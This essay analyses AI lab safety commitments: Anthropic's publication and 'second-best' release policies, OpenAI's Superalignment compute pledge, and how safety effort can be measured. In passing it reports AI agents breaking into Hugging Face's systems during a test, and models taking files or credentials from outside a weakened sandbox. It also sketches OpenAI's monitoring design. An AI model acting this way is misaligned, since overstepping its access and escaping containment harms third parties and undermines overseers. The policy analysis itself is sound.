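Anthropic's policy on publishing capabilities research could slow rivals for longer than holding back a model, since it still applies after another company launches a product. Anthropic counts a wide range of work as capabilities research, including making language models more efficient and improving the algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But the company wrote only that it "generally" doesn't publish such work, so one paper about a faster training method wouldn't clearly break the policy.

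The policy also has a large gap in that it doesn't cover what Anthropic calls alignment capabilities, which include Constitutional AI. Anthropic published that method in December 2022. The co-founders recall in *Building Anthropic* that the early versions were complicated, but that they eventually needed little more than written principles and a model good at multiple-choice questions. Other companies could use the method to train better assistants with less human labour. Anthropic seems to have been aware of this. *Core views* warns that AI could speed up AI research, and cites the company's reduced dependence on human feedback, thanks to Constitutional AI, as an early sign. By Anthropic's own account, then, some of the research it published as safety work was also helping AI to advance faster.

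It is hard to tell whether Anthropic has kept to the policy. Anyone could see a paper on efficient training if Anthropic published one, but outsiders can't tell how many discoveries it has withheld. Anthropic has kept at least some information secret. For example, Amodei would tell Perrigo only that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train.

Investors would also want secrecy. Anthropic's executives told Perrigo that "proprietary algorithms" would help keep the company independent and at the frontier. The policy is therefore weak evidence that safety constrained Anthropic, even if it does slow the spread of dangerous methods. A commercial company would be much less inclined to publish safety techniques that also improve competitors' products, but Anthropic published Constitutional AI. Publishing such techniques gives up more commercial advantage than secrecy does, though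 it does less to slow anyone down.

The other part of the policy, caution about demonstrating frontier capabilities, has become hard to reconcile with selling frontier models, because every launch shows rivals what is possible. Anthropic has also demonstrated capabilities without a launch. In April 2026 it published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly because it was so good at hacking. As *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland's DGI, explains, Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before less responsible developers had equally capable models.

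In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus argues that Mythos repeats a trick AI companies have used for seven years: "scare, hype, release." The description fits GPT-2 reasonably well, but not the first Claude, which Anthropic kept quiet about until it was ready to sell it. It fits Mythos only partly. Anthropic certainly got publicity, and in June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. But before that release, the defenders could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. That is much closer to what Bostrom proposed than anything OpenAI's partners could do with GPT-2, though announcing the model so publicly also gave competitors a reason to hurry.

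## Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Several early supporters believed that Anthropic would never release a model better than its rivals' best, and its decision to hold back the first Claude was consistent with that belief. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4, critics accused it of breaking a promise. Some Anthropic employees replied that the company had never made one.

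### How the policy would work

Under the supposed policy, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier and study them privately, but sell only models that a competitor had already matched. For example, if the best public model solved 60 per cent of a set of programming problems and Anthropic had trained one that solved 80 per cent, it would sell a model that solved about 60 per cent and keep the better one for its researchers until somebody else released its equal.

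The main objection to a careful lab's effect on the field is that its products provoke rivals into racing, as in the worked example above. A lab that never released the best model might avoid provoking them while still giving its safety researchers the most advanced systems. If every lab followed this rule, no launch would ever advance the public frontier.

The policy wouldn't remove all the pressure to race, though. A good second-best product takes customers from the leader, which may then rush its next model and, as in the 2013 race model, take fewer precautions. The policy also doesn't limit how powerful a model Anthropic may train, so it doesn't protect against an accident inside the company.

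### Who remembers hearing it

The most detailed recollection comes from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI who talked with Dario Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. Branwen understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling but release only "second-best models" to the public, catching up after others moved first so that it could stay relevant without feeding the race.

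Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, also came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic had made a promise. A comment below the forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* quotes him describing it as a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". His original message is no longer online, but another forum user confirms having seen it.

Mikhail Samin, who published a long essay in late 2025 calling Anthropic untrustworthy, reported that a third person, Nishad Singh, had the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh is a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to Jaan Tallinn, FTX had bought about $500 million of Anthropic's non-voting shares. Samin also wrote that Anthropic's leaders made the promise to prospective employees, but he keeps most of his sources anonymous, so outsiders can't check this.

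Some employees described something similar but looser. One told a forum user that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it might speed up the race. Amodei's public remarks were looser still. In a 2022 podcast for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, he said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other organisations, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic hadn't caused the acceleration around ChatGPT, but had since done a lot "to stay on the frontier".

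These are different rules, and a company could keep one while breaking another. Amodei's 2022 remark was about the size of the models Anthropic trained, Branwen remembered a limit on what Anthropic released, and Moskovitz's version would allow a launch that advanced the frontier slightly. Still, anybody who heard any of these versions before ChatGPT would have been surprised to see Anthropic try to lead the market.

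Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, talked regularly with senior Anthropic staff before he joined, but wrote that he had "basically never heard of this" before Claude 3. He had heard that Anthropic wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety. He attributed the dispute to an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. Another participant replied that a different employee had called the idea widespread in 2022, and sent Hubinger the exact words privately. Hubinger thought the words described general strategy, which he had always understood to fall short of a commitment.

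Hubinger's account shows that Anthropic didn't tell everybody the same thing. But Branwen and Moskovitz had both spoken to Amodei himself, so secondhand reports can't explain what they believed. If they were mistaken, either Amodei expressed himself badly or two quite different people misunderstood him in much the same way.

### What Anthropic put in writing

Nobody has produced a written promise not to push the frontier. The closest thing is a remark in *Core views* that Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems was "smaller", which is still consistent with releasing a model somewhat better than anyone else's. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as Samin quotes it, says the company's purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI. It includes nothing like OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause.

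The company's funding announcements don't mention a limit on releases either, though investors would presumably want to know if its products could never be better than a competitor's. When Anthropic announced its second large round in 2022, Amodei described what sounds like a research programme to study how AI systems improve predictably with scale and how abilities and safety problems emerge unpredictably. A year later Anthropic raised another $450 million and wrote that it "was founded to build AI products that people can rely on" and to produce research on AI's opportunities and risks.

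Anthropic was more ambitious in private. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a document for investors in which the company planned to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI then available. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

Many readers took this as proof that Anthropic was racing, but Branwen saw no direct contradiction with what Amodei had told him, because a company can be far ahead without selling its best model. It might hold back improvements and release them only when a newcomer threatened to catch up, which would discourage anyone from spending $10 billion on trying. Others suggested that "anyone" meant new companies and not OpenAI. Critics thought this was a strange reading of a request for a billion dollars, and doubted that investors would fund a company that had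 promised never to beat its main rival. Branwen replied that OpenAI had raised billions while telling investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

Branwen is right that the document doesn't break the second-best rule as he remembered it. But the rule was meant to avoid a race, and a company has joined one if it expects the leaders to pull away for good and asks for money to be one of them. ChatGPT appeared between his conversation with Amodei and the leak, so the two may reflect a change of plan rather than different stories for different audiences.

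### From Claude 1 to Claude 3

Anthropic's first two public models were consistent with the supposed policy. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, which was clearly stronger. Claude 2, which followed in July, could read much longer documents than other good models but was otherwise well behind GPT-4. However, a company that was trying to lead and failing would have released the same products, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic was holding back.

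Claude 3 was the first real test. Anthropic wrote that Opus, the largest version, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks, and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Defenders replied that Claude 3 hadn't "meaningfully" advanced the frontier, because it did much better than GPT-4 only on a test of graduate-level science, and a newer version of GPT-4 beat it on some benchmarks. OpenAI had also released the original GPT-4 a year earlier and was presumably working on something better.

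Some defenders also discounted the announcement as ordinary marketing. Oliver Habryka objected that a company could escape almost any commitment if nobody could hold its public statements against it. He has the better argument, because the supposed policy was meant to avoid alarming competitors, and an advertisement that Claude leads the world can alarm them even if it exaggerates.

The complaint was more about honesty than about danger. A forum poll suggested that most participants didn't think releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that the release might even slow the field by dividing investors' money. Investors might give OpenAI X if it had a monopoly on the best model, but only X/3 to each of two comparable companies, because profits would be lower and the winner uncertain. Total investment would then fall by a third.

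That works only if competition reduces expected profits by more than it attracts new money. So far investors show little sign of losing interest. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round it reported in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Anthropic raised $65 billion two months later. OpenAI might have raised more without a rival, but the argument holds only if it would have raised more than the two companies did together.

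### What Anthropic said when challenged

In the weeks after the launch, Anthropic didn't publicly say whether it had ever made such a commitment. At a social event, some employees told a forum user that staying behind the frontier had never been an explicit policy, though it might have been among the company's "de facto strategic priorities" a couple of years earlier.

Another forum user asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. By this user's account, the company said it didn't, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. This answers the question about current policy, but not what Amodei told people in 2022. It also undermines the defence that Claude 3 hadn't really advanced the frontier, since Anthropic thought it had.

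Hubinger pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, under which Anthropic's safety measures determine what it may train and release. Some people had read this as an extra restriction on a company that would stay at or behind the frontier anyway. But the two rules can give opposite answers:

| Anthropic's new model | Second-best rule | Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
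| Better than any rival's, and the safety measures are sufficient | Wait | Release |
| No better than a rival's, but the safety measures are insufficient | Release | Wait |

The Responsible Scaling Policy is stricter than the second-best rule about harm from Anthropic's own models, because a rival's dangerous release doesn't justify one by Anthropic. But the policy doesn't address the harm a safe, impressive product can do by making competitors hurry, which was the reason for the second-best rule. Replacing that rule with the policy would be a large change of strategy, and Anthropic didn't present the policy as one.

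By 2026 Anthropic was openly competing for the lead. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft in which the company called its next model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, and Tech Brew reported that it led nearly every major benchmark. The testing company Andon Labs found it worse than its predecessor at some business tasks (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's finance chief said the $65 billion would help the company stay at the frontier of research. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) said the company had spent the winter and spring "conquering the frontier".

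The leaked draft was about Claude Mythos. Anthropic limited that model's first release, which resembles the old policy, but it did so out of concern about hacking, and that danger would have remained even if a rival had an equally capable model. The company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" is close to the opposite of what Branwen remembered.

### A broken promise, a misunderstanding or a useful ambiguity

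The case that Anthropic broke a promise depends mostly on Moskovitz, who used the word "commitment", and on Samin's report about Singh. Branwen remembered a policy, which a company may change without breaking its word. It is also unclear when Moskovitz and Amodei talked. If they talked before ChatGPT was released, Amodei may have been describing a sincere plan that he later abandoned. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued about Samin's essay that heads of labs sometimes need to change their minds and that a gap between words and actions doesn't by itself show deception.

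A pure misunderstanding is less likely. It would explain Hubinger's experience and the differences in wording, but not why people who spoke to Amodei directly remembered such similar things, or why employees agreed that holding back had once been a priority. Anthropic probably intended something like the second-best rule in 2022. One AI safety researcher thinks it was probably good that Anthropic advanced the frontier, but concluded that its leaders had been either dishonest or careless in predicting their own behaviour.

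The best-supported reading is that Anthropic loosely intended not to push the frontier, let some supporters treat this as a firm commitment, and didn't tell them when its plans changed. The ambiguity was useful to Anthropic. Moskovitz and FTX had put money into the company, and an engineer who worried about an AI race would be more willing to join a lab that seemed to be staying out of it. Investors in 2023, meanwhile, could read about a plan to get so far ahead that competitors couldn't catch up. This doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders created the ambiguity on purpose, but after March 2024 they knew about it and could have ended it with a short public statement.

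The supposed policy was a weak constraint on Anthropic from the start, because a private assurance is easy to give and the company faced no clear penalty for dropping it. The power shift that Patell and Guest describe also fits this case well. Anthropic gave up little revenue by staying in second place when it had no product, but stood to give up far more once ChatGPT had shown how much the best product might earn.

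Emails or notes from Amodei's conversations with Moskovitz, Singh and Branwen would do most to settle the matter, especially if they are dated and show whether he described a commitment or a current plan. Recruitment messages from 2021 and 2022 would show whether Anthropic used the idea to attract staff. Records of internal discussions before the launch of Claude 3 would matter just as much. If managers debated whether the launch would break an earlier assurance, that would greatly strengthen the case for a broken promise. If they knew what supporters believed and chose not to correct it, the ambiguity was deliberate. If nobody raised the subject, Hubinger's explanation would look much more plausible.

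## Staff, compute and papers devoted to safety

For safety to gain on capabilities, a lab has to put some of its people, chips and money into safety work, and it can count all three. A promise about how much it will commit should therefore be easier to check than a private assurance about future releases. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to controlling superintelligence. Labs have published few such figures since, and those few are easy to misread.

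### What to count

Headcount is the simplest measure, but it gives a researcher with three chips the same weight as one with three thousand. It also leaves out AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Suppose a lab has 20 safety researchers, who each keep one agent running, and 80 capabilities researchers, who each keep an average of 3.6 running. The lab's overall average is then about 3.1, but the safety team, with 20 per cent of the staff, accounts for only about 10 per cent of the combined human and agent hours.

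Computing power, or *compute*, is scarce at a frontier lab, so giving it to one team usually means refusing it to another. But some safety projects, such as training one large model to supervise another, need far more compute than others, such as tracing the mechanisms inside a small model. If a lab gives safety a small share of its compute, that may therefore reflect the kind of safety research it does rather than how much it values that research.

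Funding figures often cover several purposes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its non-profit had committed $25 billion to two areas, curing disease and "AI resilience", and would invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. Only part of that will pay for safety research. The $7.5 million OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, is a clearer figure, but it excludes OpenAI's spending on its own alignment work.

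With all these measures, the hardest problem is deciding what counts as safety. Here is an invented lab, leaving out its product staff and the chips that serve its customers:

| Type of work | Staff | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 100 | 4% |
| Research that serves both safety and capabilities | 150 | 16% |
| Monitoring and product safeguards | 100 | 10% |
| Capabilities research | 450 | 70% |

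The share of its resources that the lab can truthfully claim to devote to safety depends on which rows it counts. The first row alone gives 12.5 per cent of these staff and 4 per cent of this compute. Adding the second row raises the figures to 31 and 20 per cent, and adding the third raises them to 44 and 30 per cent.

Work that advances both safety and capabilities is common. Training from human feedback is the best-known case. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), uses it as an example of how concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His other example is checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which became possible only once OpenAI had built models that reason in writing. The forum essay *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past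 decade that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Even if that is too strong, the overlap is a good reason to report mixed work separately, so that a lab can't count it as whichever kind looks better.

Shares and totals can also move in opposite directions. A lab that goes from 50 safety researchers out of 500 staff to 200 out of 4,000 has quadrupled its safety team but halved the team's share of staff. It can announce record investment in safety while failing to meet the aim as applied to individual firms.

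### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people within four years, and acknowledged that it had no solution yet. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute.

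OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the company's compute pledge in two ways. In the opening lines, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it says the compute will go "to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over four years, and that it expects "many teams to contribute". Someone who read only the opening would reasonably conclude that the new team was getting the compute.

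The amount of compute OpenAI had pledged was also unclear. "Secured to date" seems to mean what OpenAI had in July 2023, so the pledge wouldn't grow as the company acquired more chips. But the South China Morning Post reported it as a share of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. OpenAI also gave no timetable. According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the promised compute in the last year.

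Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its supply then doubled every year, to 800,000 in the fourth year. The readings differ enormously:

| What the pledge might mean | Chips in the first year | Chips in the fourth year | Share of fourth-year supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20,000 | 160,000 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 compute, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2.5% |
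| 5% of the 2023 compute a year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| 1% of the 2023 compute for three years, then the rest | 1,000 | 17,000 | 2.1% |

OpenAI has since committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. A share of its 2023 compute is therefore probably a very small part of what it uses now.

In May 2024 Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received close to a fifth of even the 2023 compute. Six people familiar with its work told him that it got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

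Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Some of the sources feared losing their shares, since OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements at the time to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. Saunders (2024), a former member of the team, has given a similar account under his own name. He told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its most important members quit after a struggle for resources.

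Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage became worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more chips. If they are right, the pledge depended on Sutskever's standing rather than on a rule for dividing OpenAI's compute.

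Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point". He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, though by then he had not helped run the team for about six months.

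OpenAI closed the team that month and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with the rest of its research. Altman replied to Leike that "we have a lot more to do", and he and Greg Brockman promised rigorous testing and a close link between safety and capabilities work.

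Integration has advantages, because researchers who work alongside the people training a model have a better chance of changing how it is trained. But closing the team also removed the most obvious budget for outsiders to ask about. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August. Kokotajlo had resigned because he no longer trusted the company's leaders.

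That summer, members of the US Senate (2024) asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the 20 per cent commitment. Altman answered in a post, quoted by NDTV, that "as we said last july" OpenAI would allocate at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". In its reply to the senators, the company likewise maintained that it had never meant the pledge for a single team.

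OpenAI is right that the 2023 announcement mentioned many teams, but Altman's version changes what the compute is for. The announcement reserved it for superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's safeguards also count toward the target, OpenAI could meet it without doing any more research on superintelligence.

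Managers refused chips for experiments the team wanted to run at the time. The best defence of OpenAI is that a late start would have suited the plan, since an automated researcher needs most of its compute once it exists, but that doesn't explain the refusals. The pledge helped OpenAI recruit, as the announcement ended with an appeal for applicants. OpenAI didn't have to give anything up until the team asked for the chips, and by then it had a very popular product that also needed them.

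### Is monitoring research?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, during a security test. OpenAI responded by monitoring much more of its internal work. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning and can alert staff. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, which labs do during some kinds of training as well as for customers.

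Safety monitoring probably takes much less of OpenAI's compute than Constantin (2026) suggested in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* by calling it "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". Monitoring adds 20% to the compute used by the inference it covers, so if monitored inference takes 30 of every 100 units of compute, monitoring takes another 6. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how much of its compute it monitors, so the true proportion is unknown.

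Running a monitor shows whether a model is behaving properly, but it isn't research because it applies an existing method to one company's systems. Research includes designing a better detector or studying what the detectors missed, and other labs can use the results. OpenAI lists monitoring and alignment as separate safeguards.

Counting monitoring as research would also distort the ratio of safety to capabilities work. The compute needed for monitoring grows in proportion to the work monitored, so if OpenAI monitored all its capabilities work, it would have 0.2 units of "safety" compute for every unit of capabilities compute, however fast its capabilities work progressed. A lab could therefore have a ratio that seemed reasonable while doing no safety research.

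Monitoring uses chips that OpenAI could have used to train a better model. This is an installment cost in Quek's sense because OpenAI bears it for as long as it keeps monitoring. But a purely commercial company would also want to stop its agents from hacking other businesses.

Restricting dangerous work doesn't necessarily free compute for safety research either. On 7 August OpenAI limited its new model Astra to more secure research environments because of the model's hacking ability. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of that loss. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2 per cent. OpenAI reported that researchers had found other uses for the chips, but it didn't separate safety work from capabilities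 work.

### Papers and grades

Outsiders can count papers without a lab's help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a list of technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman began the list, which excludes capabilities research, papers on chatbots' factual errors and the reports that accompany new models.

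The list is one of 37 indicators in the index, which grades nine companies in six areas. These include current harms, governance and "existential safety", meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems. Seven experts read evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and five companies' survey answers. They graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

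| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Papers 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | D+ | F | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | F | F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
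| Mistral | F | F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell by about a third. This doesn't show that Google DeepMind cut its safety research. One paper may take a month and another a year, and the standard for inclusion may have shifted when the institute's own staff took over the list from Stein-Perlman in mid-2025. A lab may also have good reason not to publish, for instance when a paper would help people get around its safeguards.

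Comparing safety papers with capabilities papers would be even worse. Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capabilities research, so it would appear to work almost entirely on safety.

The grades are a poor measure of inputs, since the reviewers also considered each company's strategy, internal monitoring and support for outside researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same grade for existential safety, though Anthropic had 46 papers on the list and OpenAI had 28. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also isn't neutral on everything it measures, since one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

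An older study looked at which kinds of safety research the labs were publishing. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 into nine approaches. Because some research stays unpublished, they also considered how much reason a company would have to pursue each approach. They identified three areas with few or no papers where they didn't expect the companies' incentives to grow much stronger:

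- "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them
- the safety of many AI systems interacting
- systems that are safe by design

Papers in areas like these are better evidence that a lab puts safety first than papers on work that also makes its chatbot more reliable. The first gap has probably narrowed, because Anthropic and OpenAI both now mentor outside researchers on model organisms. The second now looks serious, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working as a group.

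The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2 per cent of all AI research, even though the number of safety articles had roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. The figure is a poor guide to the balance inside the labs, because most AI articles, such as those on spotting crop disease in photographs, have nothing to do with frontier models. If 2 per cent were the field's true ratio, the multiplier in the worked example above would be 49 instead of nine, and a careful new lab could provoke a great deal of racing before it did harm by that measure.

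### A third of the budget

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. If exactly a third went to these and the rest to capabilities, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending would be 0.5. Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who co-wrote the paper, were among the seven experts who graded companies for the 2026 index.

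A fixed share is easy to understand and would prevent a lab from letting safety shrink as a proportion of a growing budget, but it would also reward labs for relabelling other work as safety. The invented lab above passes the test only if it measures the share in staff and counts monitoring, safeguards and all its mixed research as safety. A large share also doesn't guarantee much safety, since racing labs may expand capabilities research at the same time, as they do in Gan's model.

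Nobody outside the leading labs can tell how far they are from devoting a third of their resources to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has "always devoted a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. Anthropic's publications make this believable, but he gives no number, and "substantial" might mean 5 per cent or 40 per cent. The fraction also includes public communication as well as research.

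The Future of Life Institute asked companies in its survey for the approximate number of technical staff on their safety research teams. OpenAI listed eight areas of work and Anthropic listed several teams, but neither gave a number. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave one, reporting more than ten people. Its team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's restrictions, which explains why it has safety staff but no papers on the list.

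### What a lab could disclose

The survey question is a good model for disclosure, because it asked companies to count each person once, by main team, and to distinguish product safety from longer-term research. A lab could answer it without telling competitors much. To show whether safety was gaining on capabilities, it would also need to publish:

- the compute it actually used, as opposed to budgeted or pledged, for safety research, mixed research, monitoring, capabilities research and serving customers
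- staff and spending in the same categories, with grants to outsiders listed separately
- totals as well as shares, for several years, under definitions that stay the same
- how much of the compute its safety teams requested they received

The last item would have revealed the trouble with Superalignment within months. If totals are commercially sensitive, a lab could set its first year's total at 100 and report later years relative to that, while showing the real figures to an auditor. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could serve as auditors, since Amodei wants them to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. They would need access to records of who used which chips, because a team's official budget doesn't show whether managers approved its requests.

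In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use a fifth of its compute supply at the time for aligning superintelligence over four years. It could begin by publishing a table of compute by year and purpose, which would show whether it had kept that promise by July 2027.

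## Whether safety has kept up with capabilities

OpenAI wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise. That ratio compares results, so the resources a lab gives to safety research don't show on their own whether safety is gaining on capabilities. A lab could give a third of its chips to safety research and still learn little.

### Why the two have no common unit

Capability is hard to measure even by itself. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it has no interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, because one extra point might reflect a trivial gain or a huge one.

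Calculating a ratio between safety and capabilities requires a scale for each, and the result depends heavily on the method of counting, as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 illustrates. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anthropic also tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5.

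| What one counts | Capability gain | Safety gain | Safety gain ÷ capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 10.2% more flaws found | 0.2% more scenarios without a violation | 0.02 |
| Failures | 44% fewer flaws missed | 6% fewer scenarios with a violation | 0.14 |

The ratio is nearly seven times higher when counting failures, although the models and results are the same. The choice of comparison model matters even more. The older Mythos 5 broke out in 39 per cent of scenarios, so compared with that model, safety moved well ahead of capabilities.

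### Which safety tests follow capability

Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by asking a narrower question, which is whether a safety score rises by more than greater capability would explain. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to do this. They use the title word for presenting capability improvements as safety advances. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
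2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. This one sum accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and a model's position on it is its capabilities score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a very small Qwen model −7.56.
3. They took the same models' scores on safety benchmarks and reversed the scale where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
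4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two scores, which compares rankings. It is 100 per cent if the most capable model is also the safest, the second most capable is the second safest and so on, and −100 per cent if the order is exactly reversed.

The last step uses only rankings, so it doesn't need the scale that Lewis says is missing. Ren and colleagues also repeated the step with training compute instead of the capabilities score, and got broadly similar results.

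The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A safety benchmark that has an 80 per cent correlation with capabilities is therefore hard to distinguish from a capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
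| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving the kind of answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety rules) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
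| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The 2024 paper "Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely followed models' general capabilities. It was hard to predict which benchmarks would follow this pattern. For instance, more capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but were also more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

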